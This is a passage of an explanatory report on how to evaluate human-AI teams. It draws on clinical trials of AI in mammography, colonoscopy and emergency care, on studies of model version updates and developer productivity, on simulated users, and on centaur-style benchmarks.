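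The older software put marks on most healthy women's mammograms. MASAI's AI marked only examinations with a score of 8 or more, a group designed to contain about three in ten examinations. Radiologists also saw the score, which was higher when cancer was more likely. The researchers wanted this to make them more alert with high-risk examinations and less inclined to recall women with low-risk ones.

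Other modern systems have produced smaller gains in different workflows. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI raised detection by only 4% to 5%. They suggest the workflow may explain the difference, but the software also differed. Workflow may become more important if the models stop improving. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* found that several systems had nearly the same accuracy on Norwegian data, with an area under the curve of about 0.92 to 0.93, and suggested that the remaining challenge may be how to combine AI and radiologists.

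**The outcome.** The Kenyan and Swedish trials look less different when we compare the outcomes closest to patients' health:

| | Outcome | Ratio with AI (95% confidence interval) | What the trial set out to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | Fewer failures |
| MASAI | Interval cancers | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) | No large increase |

Both estimates favour AI, but both intervals include no effect. The Kenyan trial's adjusted result would have passed a test designed to rule out a 20% increase in failures, but researchers must choose such a test before seeing the results. Passing it would also have been less useful in Kenya than in breast screening, where AI that is only as safe as standard practice still helps by reducing the number of readings. AI Consult did not shorten consultations, so apart from a small saving on antibiotics, the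 case for using it depends on better care.

MASAI's 29% increase in cancer detection is firmer evidence than better-rated notes, because laboratory reports on tissue samples confirmed the cancers. Both are still intermediate outcomes, and neither proves that patients live longer or feel better.

These cases can suggest an explanation but not prove one, because the good and bad results differ in the tool's role, the model's accuracy, the country, the task and the standard of comparison. The English trial of the older software is a useful clue because a similar tool performed acceptably in a different role, but its comparison also differed from the one in the American studies. Neither AI Consult's trial nor MASAI measured the AI alone, so neither can show synergy.

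A screening programme could measure what the AI's marks and risk score each contribute by randomly assigning women to four groups: two readers without AI, two readers with the marks, one or two readers depending on the risk score but without marks, and MASAI's combination of both. It would use the same AI and the same radiologists in every group and compare detection and false alarms. Comparing interval cancers as well would take far more women than MASAI's 106,000, which was barely enough for two groups.

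## How results change as people adapt and models are replaced

A closed-loop evaluation measures how a team performs at one point in time. Afterwards, operators may learn where the model fails, stop using it or lose practice in working without it, and the developer may replace the model. The Kenyan trial, for example, stopped enrolling patients in July 2025, and language models have improved greatly since then. To find out how a team performs now, evaluators have to test people again.

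### Falling use in an emergency department

Shaked is a tool built on several language models that suggests diagnoses and treatments for emergency patients. A four-week study in *Nature Medicine* followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, one with the tool and one without. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and that the researchers found no adverse events. But use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

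Doctors also opened the tool less often as their shifts went on, with the odds falling 28% for each additional hour (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a doctor who opens it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight.

Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. Syfrah (2025) reproduces a registration for what appears to be the same study. The registration describes an observational comparison of two wings, so differences in patients or staff could also have affected the results.

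Yesil blames fatigue for the fall within shifts, but the figures don't establish this, because doctors may also be busier or see different patients late in a shift. If shifts start at different times, an evaluator can compare doctors who face the same queue at the same hour but have been working for different lengths of time. Fatigue within shifts is also a poor explanation for the fall over four weeks. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned when the tool was worth opening. The odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests doctors were selective.

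Falling use makes a benefit smaller and harder to detect. If a tool prevents five errors per 100 cases in which doctors open it, it prevents 3.4 errors per 100 cases overall when they open it in 68% of cases, and 1.5 when they open it in 30%. A trial at 30% use would need about five times as many patients. The loss would be smaller if doctors kept opening the tool for the cases in which it helps most.

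The developers later reported better results. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports their claim that, after six months of use at Rambam hospital in Haifa, the tool had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. Longer use may have made the tool more helpful, but a simple comparison with earlier months would also reflect changes in staffing and patient numbers.

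Behaviour can keep changing for years, and not always in one direction. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined five years of diagnoses after radiologists received software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The highest rates of disagreement with the AI first fell and then partly recovered. The paper suggests that radiologists may have deferred to the AI too much before returning to more independent judgement. Disagreement rates alone can't show whether diagnoses got better or worse, but an evaluation at the low point would have measured different behaviour from one at the start. After five years, radiologists still differed widely from one another.

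### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied what happens to doctors' unaided work once they use such software regularly.

The study covered four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The table also includes the result for colonoscopies done with AI, taken from Scimex's *AI assistance for colonoscopies linked to health professionals'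 skill loss*.

| | Colonoscopies | Share that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 compared with 0.062), and they found cancer in eight patients, compared with six before. These are the most serious findings, but there were too few of them to rule out a change.

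Loss of skill is only one possible explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed. Haste would also lower detection with AI, and the rate with AI was below the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. Data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel would help test this explanation, but Zhou notes that the study did not report it.

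The patients also differed. For example, the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have increased detection because men are more likely to have adenomas. After adjustment for such differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and other trends over time as remaining explanations.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating in a reply printed with a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

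If the decline is real, it affects how to interpret other trials. Detection with AI was 2.9 points higher than in unaided colonoscopies in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than in unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced. Neither difference is statistically clear, but they show how AI can look helpful when it is compared with doctors whose unaided performance has declined. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the study, suggests this may have happened in earlier randomised trials in which the doctors had used AI continuously.

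### Later studies in Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
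|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but neither group's unaided detection clearly changed between the first and last phases. For the experienced doctors, the adjusted odds of unaided detection were 7% lower after AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A fall as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely in this group, though a smaller one is possible.

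The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. These doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Unaided detection might drop during regular use and recover afterwards. However, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year Japanese study, found no drop during regular use either. The hospital installed AI in half its examination rooms, and the researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 examined without it. Doctors who had detected many adenomas before AI kept improving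 in unaided work, and those who had detected fewer showed no significant change.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) notes that the Japanese study involved 53 doctors at one centre and did not assign AI at random. Three years of additional experience could also have masked a loss in unaided detection. A temporary drop remains possible, but the evidence so far doesn't establish a lasting one. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then compare the two groups' unaided detection over the same period. This would measure what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, and changes in season or workload would affect both groups.

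### When a more accurate model makes new errors

Operators who have learned where a model fails can rely on it elsewhere, but an update can change where it fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients, and she may accept those errors.

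Their *compatibility score* measures how many of the old version's right answers survive:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

Suppose the old version is right in 90 of 100 cases. Operators have learned to recognise the other 10 and decide them unaided, getting 8 right, so the team scores 98%. The new version is right in 94 cases, but 4 of its 6 errors are in cases that the old version got right, so *C* is 86/90, or about 96%. Operators who keep their old habits accept those 4 errors and still decide the same 10 cases themselves. The team's score drops to 94% (86 + 8), although the model is four percentage points more accurate. If operators learn to recognise the new version's 6 errors and correct 5 of them, the team reaches 99%.

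Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers in a game about spotting defective objects. Accepting the AI's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could also have the game judge the object for them, which earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so workers could expect to make money only by learning which objects it got wrong, such as blue squares.

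After 75 of the 150 objects, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced no new errors (for example, when the AI now failed only on small blue squares), workers earned more than they would have without it. When it did introduce new errors, workers earned less than those who kept the 80% version. The results of workers facing new errors dipped after the update, then stabilised as they learned those errors. The game gave feedback after every object, so clinicians who rarely learn whether they were right could take much longer to adjust.

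Ordinary retraining does little to prevent new errors. On data about reoffending, credit and deaths in hospital, models trained on 5,000 examples outperformed models trained on 200, but kept only 40% to 76% of the smaller models' right answers. Bansal and colleagues therefore proposed a different training objective:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D$$

*L* is the usual penalty for errors, and *D* is an additional penalty for errors on examples that the old version got right. A larger *λ<sub>c</sub>* makes the new version more compatible. Up to a point, this led to little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could clearly reduce accuracy.

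Language models show the same pattern. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, study *negative flips*, questions that the old version answers correctly and the new one doesn't. Their share of the old version's correct answers is 1 − *C*. For example, one new model named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, although its predecessor had correctly named the blue whale. On one programming test, the older models solved between 43 and 125 problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved.

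The new model's confidence best predicted negative flips on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to an answer improved the prediction more often on harder mathematics and programming. No warning sign worked best for every task and update, so an organisation would have to test the signs on its own cases. Sheng and Lu suggest sending risky questions back to the old model or to a human reviewer. They tested small open models, and the rates may differ for the much larger ones that most organisations use.

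*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found similar losses when language models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. The losses depended on the model's instructions as well as its version. Returning to the old version after a successful upgrade could make even more correct answers wrong than the upgrade had. Undoing an update can therefore also disrupt operators who have adapted to the new version.

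Neither of these language-model studies had people making decisions with the models, so they don't show how much worse a team would perform. Operators may not notice the change on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a model after an update had made it worse, and other research in which just announcing an update helped repair trust after failures. An announcement would be more useful if it named the types of cases in which the new version fails, because operators need to know where to change their habits.

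### When people will not work without AI

Comparing results with those of humans alone requires people who are willing to work without AI, and the clearest evidence that they are becoming scarce comes from software development. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 developers list 246 tasks on projects they knew well, then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed afterwards that it had saved them about 20% of their time.

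METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and explained in February 2026 why it was changing the design. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made people less willing to take part. For developers who had been in the first study, METR now estimated that AI reduced task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. METR regarded the data as unreliable and thought the true saving was probably larger.

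Holding tasks back from a study can make AI appear to save less time than it does. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 40% of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest. The average saving is 20%. If she holds back half the tasks on which AI helps, the study includes 25 of those and 50 of the others, and the measured saving falls to about 13%. Random assignment can't correct this, because she removes the tasks before assignment.

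Evaluators can limit the problem by choosing the tasks themselves or drawing them at random from a complete list of upcoming work. They should also report how many people declined to take part and why. If AI is most useful for the tasks and people left out, the measured benefit is probably too low.

These results concern software work, where developers can often choose their own tools and tasks. A hospital can decide which rooms have AI, as the Japanese one did, but its staff may also come to resist working without it. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, telling a conference that "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable". This is one executive's impression, but it suggests measuring unaided performance before introducing a tool.

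Once nobody would return to working without AI, an organisation's realistic everyday choices are between the old tool and a new one, or between the human-AI team and the AI alone. Unaided human performance still matters for outages and cyberattacks, when operators must work without the model.

### Repeating the measurement

Measuring results repeatedly requires records of every eligible case, including those in which nobody opened the tool. Korom and colleagues describe a system at Penda that let managers view the model's inputs, its coloured alerts and the final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day. An evaluator should also record the model version and its instructions, whether the operator opened the advice, the hour of the shift and how long the operator has used the tool. Plotting use and reliance by week would reveal a decline like the one in the emergency department.

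**Checking a new version.** Before switching models, the evaluator can run both versions on stored inputs with known answers and calculate accuracy and *C* for each type of case. Language models can answer the same question differently on repeated runs, so running the old version twice shows how many changes to expect by chance. In a chat tool, this check tests only replies to old messages, because operators might ask a new model different questions. The results suggest what to do next:

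| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| The version, but its outputs differ no more than two runs of the old one | Keep the earlier result and record the new version |
| Some outputs, with no cluster of new errors | Run a small bridging study |
| The new version fails on a type of case in which operators usually accept advice | Warn operators and run a new study before full use |
| The interface, the operators' role or the types of case | Run a new study |
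| Use or reliance, although the model is the same | Repeat the original comparison with current operators |

**Bridging studies.** A bridging study compares the team's decisions with the old and new versions, using operators who know the old one. It can be small because the two versions often give the same advice. Suppose they differ in 15% of cases, and the organisation wants to rule out a loss of three percentage points overall. If the entire loss comes from those cases, it amounts to 3/0.15 = 20 points among them. With a 5% one-sided error, 80% power and a standard deviation of 0.7 for the difference in scores, the study needs

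$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2 \times 0.7^2}{0.20^2} \approx 76$$

cases in which the versions differ, each decided once with either version by different operators. Testing all kinds of case, with a standard deviation of 0.5, would take about 1,720. The evaluator should still mix in cases with identical advice, because a few strange errors could make operators distrust the model everywhere. The study should also last long enough to separate a brief dip from a lasting loss.

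Such a study can determine whether the switch makes decisions noticeably worse, but not how much better the team now performs than the human alone. If the original study found a gain of eight points and the new version loses at most three, concluding that the gain is still at least five requires assuming that the original estimate was accurate and that the operators' unaided performance hasn't changed.

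Van de Sande and colleagues recommend tracking performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. If those periods fall on random days, the unaided cases will resemble the assisted ones. A department would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and more if patients of the same doctor have similar results. For a single doctor with 100 colonoscopies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so routine results can't reliably show whether that doctor's performance has declined.

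Archived cases with known answers are better for testing individuals, and they avoid withholding a helpful tool from patients. Each round should use new cases of similar difficulty so that operators can't rely on memory. People may concentrate harder during a test than at work, and this difference can help distinguish lost skill from changed habits. A doctor who still finds adenomas in test videos but misses more in unaided routine work probably has the skill and isn't using it. Practice without AI might restore a lost skill, whereas changed habits may need reminders or more time per patient. Mori told Scientific American that skill loss has no established solution yet, so a department that tries either remedy should compare it with a group that continues as before.

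## Simulated users, standard team tests and the uses left to static benchmarks

Few organisations can afford to repeat a closed-loop evaluation for every new model. Evaluators have to recruit and pay operators, and people's results vary so much that a small study is rarely conclusive. Studies can also take so long that the model is replaced before they finish. The MASAI trial took about five years to report its main outcome, while a static benchmark can score a new model overnight.

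Evaluators can save time by replacing people with simulated users, by sharing standard tests that include people, or by using static benchmarks wherever people aren't needed.

### How to build a simulated user

A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the operator or the patient in a test conversation. Chang and colleagues built one from GPT-4o to imitate the people in ChatBench. The simulator receives an exam question and writes an opening message to the chatbot. After each reply, it reads the conversation so far and either writes another message or chooses an answer.

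They then *fine-tuned* the simulator (trained it further) on the real conversations. A conversation with three user messages provides four training examples, one for each message and one for the final answer. They trained the simulator on conversations about 237 questions and tested it on the other 159. For each test question, it held ten new conversations with each chatbot. The table shows how well three methods predicted real teams' accuracy on each question.

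| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8b | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free-text | 0.49 | 0.61 | 20 points | 20 points |
| Simulator before fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.39 | 19 points | 23 points |
| Simulator after fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.65 | 15 points | 17 points |

Fine-tuning the simulator raised the correlation by 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.26 for Llama-3.1-8b. Before fine-tuning, the simulator failed to reproduce people's mistakes and greatly overestimated the teams' accuracy. Its correlations were also lower than those of the free-text benchmark, which needs no simulator. Even after fine-tuning, its correlation for Llama-3.1-8b was only slightly higher than the benchmark's (0.65 compared with 0.61).

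The test questions were new to the simulator, but the two chatbots and the subjects were not. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the simulator could predict how well people would do with a new model, which is the main reason to use a simulator.

### Simulated patients

Medical schools test students with *standardised patients*, actors who have learned to present a particular case. Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026), in *MEDPI*, argue that this method is too expensive and slow for AI systems that developers revise constantly. In their benchmark, a language model plays 366 patients with invented medical records, and the model under test plays the doctor. Each patient's memories and changing emotional state affect what the patient reveals. Nine models held 7,097 conversations, which other language models scored on up to 105 scales. GPT-5, one of the strongest, scored only 60%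 to 70% on core medical competence and patient safety.

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) makes simulated patients harder to understand by varying the severity of six barriers, such as poor memory, limited medical vocabulary and reluctance to admit drinking. A second component checks every medical claim against the patient's record and has the simulator rewrite any it invented. For example, a patient with diabetes can call it "sugar", but a patient without diabetes is not allowed to mention a diabetes pill. The barriers lowered the diagnostic accuracy of seven openly available models by 15 to 25 percentage points.

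*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) presents the same case through simulated patients with different education, emotions, language skills and occupations. It turns 1,387 published cases into structured records and tests 15 models as doctors. Accuracy was 13 to 39 points lower in conversation than when the models received the whole record. The ranking changed too. GPT-4o beat HuatuoGPT, a medical model, by 67% to 61% with the whole record, but lost by 32% to 36% in conversation. Accuracy also differed by 7 to 8 points between patients with the least and the most education.

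| Simulator | What the researchers vary | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| MedPI | Reason for the visit, the patient's aim, medical history and emotions | Experts can review a sample of conversations, but this is optional |
| VeriSim | Six communication barriers and their severity | A physician and a nurse rated the conversations for truth and realism |
| MedRoundsQA | The patient's background and manner, with the same medical facts | The researchers compared patients' answers with the record, compared automatic scores with physicians' judgements, and tried other models as the patient |

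These checks can show that a simulated patient sounds plausible and sticks to the facts, but not that real patients would tell the model the same things. In MedRoundsQA, using a different language model as the patient changed accuracy by at most two points. This is only partly reassuring, because language models may all differ from real patients in the same way.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

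Two studies from 2026 tested this directly with τ-bench, a benchmark for AI customer service agents. A simulated customer has a goal, such as changing a flight, and the agent must achieve it while following the company's rules. Software then checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The table shows how one simulator's messages differed from people's.

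| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give all the details at once, while a real customer might start with only a first name and a request for help. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the real customers, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

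People also considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that the software had marked as failures. Neither judgement is fully reliable, because customers cannot see the database and other researchers have found errors in τ-bench's tasks and scoring.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used 18 of the shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They defined difficulty by how often an agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer, from never to always. They then measured the average gap between simulated and real customers across the levels:

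$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{i} w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's success rate at level *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the human conversations at that level. Because the levels are evenly spaced, the simulated success rate averages 50%. The success rate with real customers in the United States was close to this, at 45.2%, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with real customers on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and in 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

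Part of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks probably ended up at the hardest level by chance. Running the simulator again on the same tasks would show how much of the error remains.

The agent's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

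### How to validate a simulator

The best evidence that a simulator works is that it predicts results with real people on tasks it has not seen. An evaluator can check this in five steps:

1. **Collect real conversations** with several models, and set aside some tasks and at least one model before adjusting the simulator.
2. **Compare accuracy on each question.** The simulator should predict team accuracy better than the model's static score does. If five people answer a question and their true accuracy is 70%, the standard error is 20 points, so even a perfect simulator won't match the data exactly.
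3. **Compare the rankings of models** and the gaps between them. A simulator that adds ten points to every model's score can still identify the best one, while a simulator with the right average can choose the wrong one.
4. **Compare the types of error.** In ChatBench, people often left out information that the model needed. If a simulated team fails equally often because the simulator rejects good advice, its results will point developers to the wrong remedy.
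5. **Change the model's behaviour** and see whether simulated users respond as people do.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) distinguishes how often a simulator objects to a chatbot's replies from whether it objects more when the chatbot challenges the user's opinion. A simulator may object as often as people do on average, yet not object more when challenged. Such a simulator could not show how people would react to a more argumentative chatbot. The paper's method is to take real conversations, have a simulator write the user's next message, and compare it with what the person actually wrote.

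Developers who train assistants with simulators also need to test the resulting assistants with real people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) does this by training assistants with different simulators and having people compare the assistants. It argues for basing simulators on records of human behaviour instead of having a model play a role. A simulator that passes these checks for customer service must be checked again for medicine, where users know and care about different things.

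### Centaur evaluations

Another way to save effort is to standardise the test while keeping human participants. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes *centaur evaluations*, in which a person and an AI solve tasks together. It argues that benchmarks influence what developers build, so testing AI alone encourages systems that replace people. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case.

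Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* lists what such a test must specify:

- **The human:** who takes part and what training they receive. Developers could bring their own participants or draw on a common pool.
- **The interface:** what the person and the model can see and do, and how they submit an answer.
- **The scoring:** how the test measures results, including any limits on time and computing.
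- **Transcripts (optional):** records of the interaction, which help explain failures.

The proposal treats a model's results as a function of two resources:

$$Y = f(K, L)$$

Performance is *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is the amount of computing, such as the number of *tokens* (pieces of text) the model processes, and *L* is the person's time in minutes. The human alone scores *f*(0, *L*), the AI alone *f*(*K*, 0) and the team *f*(*K*, *L*). If a team scores 70% with ten minutes of human time per task and 76% with 20, each extra minute adds 0.6 percentage points on average. An organisation can compare that gain with the cost of the time. Two models may also need different amounts of human time to reach the same team score.

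### What standard team tests have found

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), the coding benchmark mentioned earlier, puts the proposal into practice for programming. Programmers and an AI agent together solved 31% of its problems, far more than either alone. Forty-five students and recent graduates each attempted two tasks with the agent and two without, with an hour for each.

The teams used more than four times as many tokens per task as the agent alone, so the two conditions did not have the same *K*. The extra tokens probably don't explain the result, though, because the agent solved only 3.1% of tasks even with ten attempts at each.

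The choice of tasks matters more, because it made synergy likely. Luo and colleagues accepted a type of task only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of its examples and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. They also added tedious work that slows down unaided programmers. They acknowledge that better models may solve the tasks alone. They tested models available in July 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then.

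*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives people a smaller role. An AI agent attempts 322 real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Expert freelancers grade each result against a list of requirements, and the agent can use their comments to try again.

| Agent | Jobs completed at first | Jobs completed after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
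| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

Some of these gains may come from the second attempt itself. A comparison in which agents try again without comments would show how much the feedback adds.

Yi and colleagues also calculate when human help is worth its cost. If *c* is the cost of a method and *s* its success rate, the extra help pays for itself when a finished job is worth more than

$$V^{*} = \frac{c_{\text{with help}} - c_{\text{AI alone}}}{s_{\text{with help}} - s_{\text{AI alone}}}$$

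For Claude Sonnet 4, the difference in success rates is about 0.115. If feedback and a second attempt cost an extra $6 per job on average, they pay off for jobs worth more than about $52.

Other standard tests use models in place of the human teammate. QANTA, a trivia competition for AI systems, uses GPT-4o-mini as the human in its team rounds. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) uses scripted teammates and scores each model only on tasks it can do alone, which separates poor teamwork from a lack of ability. In *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), strong models either did seven kinds of work themselves or wrote advice for a weaker model. In five of the seven, the model that did the work best was not the best adviser. In three, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the strong models.

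Tests in which a weak model plays the user are easy to repeat, and they give further evidence that a good problem solver can be a poor assistant. But people might reject advice, good or bad, that the weak model follows.

### When the people differ

A static benchmark can give every model the same questions, but scores from team tests also depend on who took part. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the same agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points. Two laboratories could therefore report very different scores for the same model because they recruited different people.

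*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of problems that combine several skills, reports one score for all 195 people who used AI and another for the 15 who scored highest. The second score is probably higher than those 15 people would get if they were tested again, since some of them will have been lucky.

Reporting the gain over people working alone helps, but it doesn't make results from different laboratories fully comparable. Suppose one laboratory's participants score 60% alone and 75% with model X, while another's score 75% alone and 82% with model Y. Y has the higher team score and X the larger gain, but we can't tell from either which model is better, because Y's participants started out stronger and had less room to improve.

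The fairest comparison randomly assigns people from one pool to the models. When that is impractical, each laboratory can also test a shared reference model with some of its participants, and compare new models by how much they outperform it. This assumes that the difference between two models is similar across the laboratories' participants. The reference model also has to remain available. Seshadri and colleagues could not use Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of τ-bench's original models, because its developer retired it in October 2025. A model that researchers can download and keep avoids this problem.

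### What static benchmarks do better

A static benchmark can screen out weak models before the rest are tested with people. A hospital with ten candidate models would need 4,000 human decisions to test each one on 400, but only 800 if a benchmark eliminated eight of them. The cut-off should be lenient, because a model's lead can shrink once people use it, as it did in ChatBench, and a less accurate model can be the better assistant. A benchmark is no use for screening if every candidate scores 98% on it or if the models may have seen its answers in training.

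Static benchmarks are still useful for checking for regressions. Running the old and new versions of a model on the same stored cases reveals errors that a team test could miss or confuse with differences between people.

Static benchmarks are useful for testing rare cases. If a dangerous drug interaction occurs once in 1,000 visits, a clinic would need about 300,000 visits to see 300 examples, but a benchmark can include 300 archived or invented ones. If the model gets them all right, its true error rate on such cases is probably below 1%, since the upper 95% confidence limit after *n* cases without an error is about 3/*n*. This result doesn't show whether a busy clinician will act on the model's warning.

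Another laboratory can repeat a static benchmark with the same model, inputs and settings. Language models may still vary their answers, but running each question many times costs little. Human operators can't repeat a case under the same conditions, because they have already seen it once.

A static benchmark is also the natural choice when no person can change the decision before it takes effect, provided the test inputs resemble those the system receives in actual use.

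### Situations the team never reached

A closed-loop evaluation also leaves some situations untested, because the team's behaviour determines which ones arise. If no operator in a study overrides the model, the results can't show what happens after an override. If clinicians never ask about alcohol, the study won't test how the model handles the answer.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, demonstrate the problem in a simulation without human operators. They divided an automated policy into 24 parts, each responsible for certain conditions, and ran it at three levels of demand, which gave 72 combinations to evaluate. They scored a combination only if the policy had used that part often enough, and 17 did not meet this requirement. A conventional report might have counted those 17 as working because nothing had gone wrong.

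They then planted faults in 54 of the remaining combinations. Their method detected none of the faults when each affected about 15% of a part's normal activity. At 50% it detected 35 or 37, depending on how they had placed the faults, and at 95% it detected all 54. The amount of activity passing through the faulty area predicted detection better than the area's size did. A serious fault can therefore stay hidden if the system rarely uses the part that contains it.

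Zhu and Chang recommend refusing to score what the data do not cover, reporting each conclusion separately, and renewing the reference data when conditions change. Their thresholds suit their simulation, but the principle also applies to human-AI teams. An evaluator can list the important situations beforehand, count how often each one occurred, and mark those that occurred less than a minimum number of times as "not evaluated" instead of "no problems found".

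An ordinary study of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of missing a situation that arises in one case in 1,000. Evaluators can add such situations to simulated consultations, or instruct a simulated patient to withhold a key symptom. They should report these results separately so that the added cases don't distort the estimate of performance in everyday use.

### An order of testing

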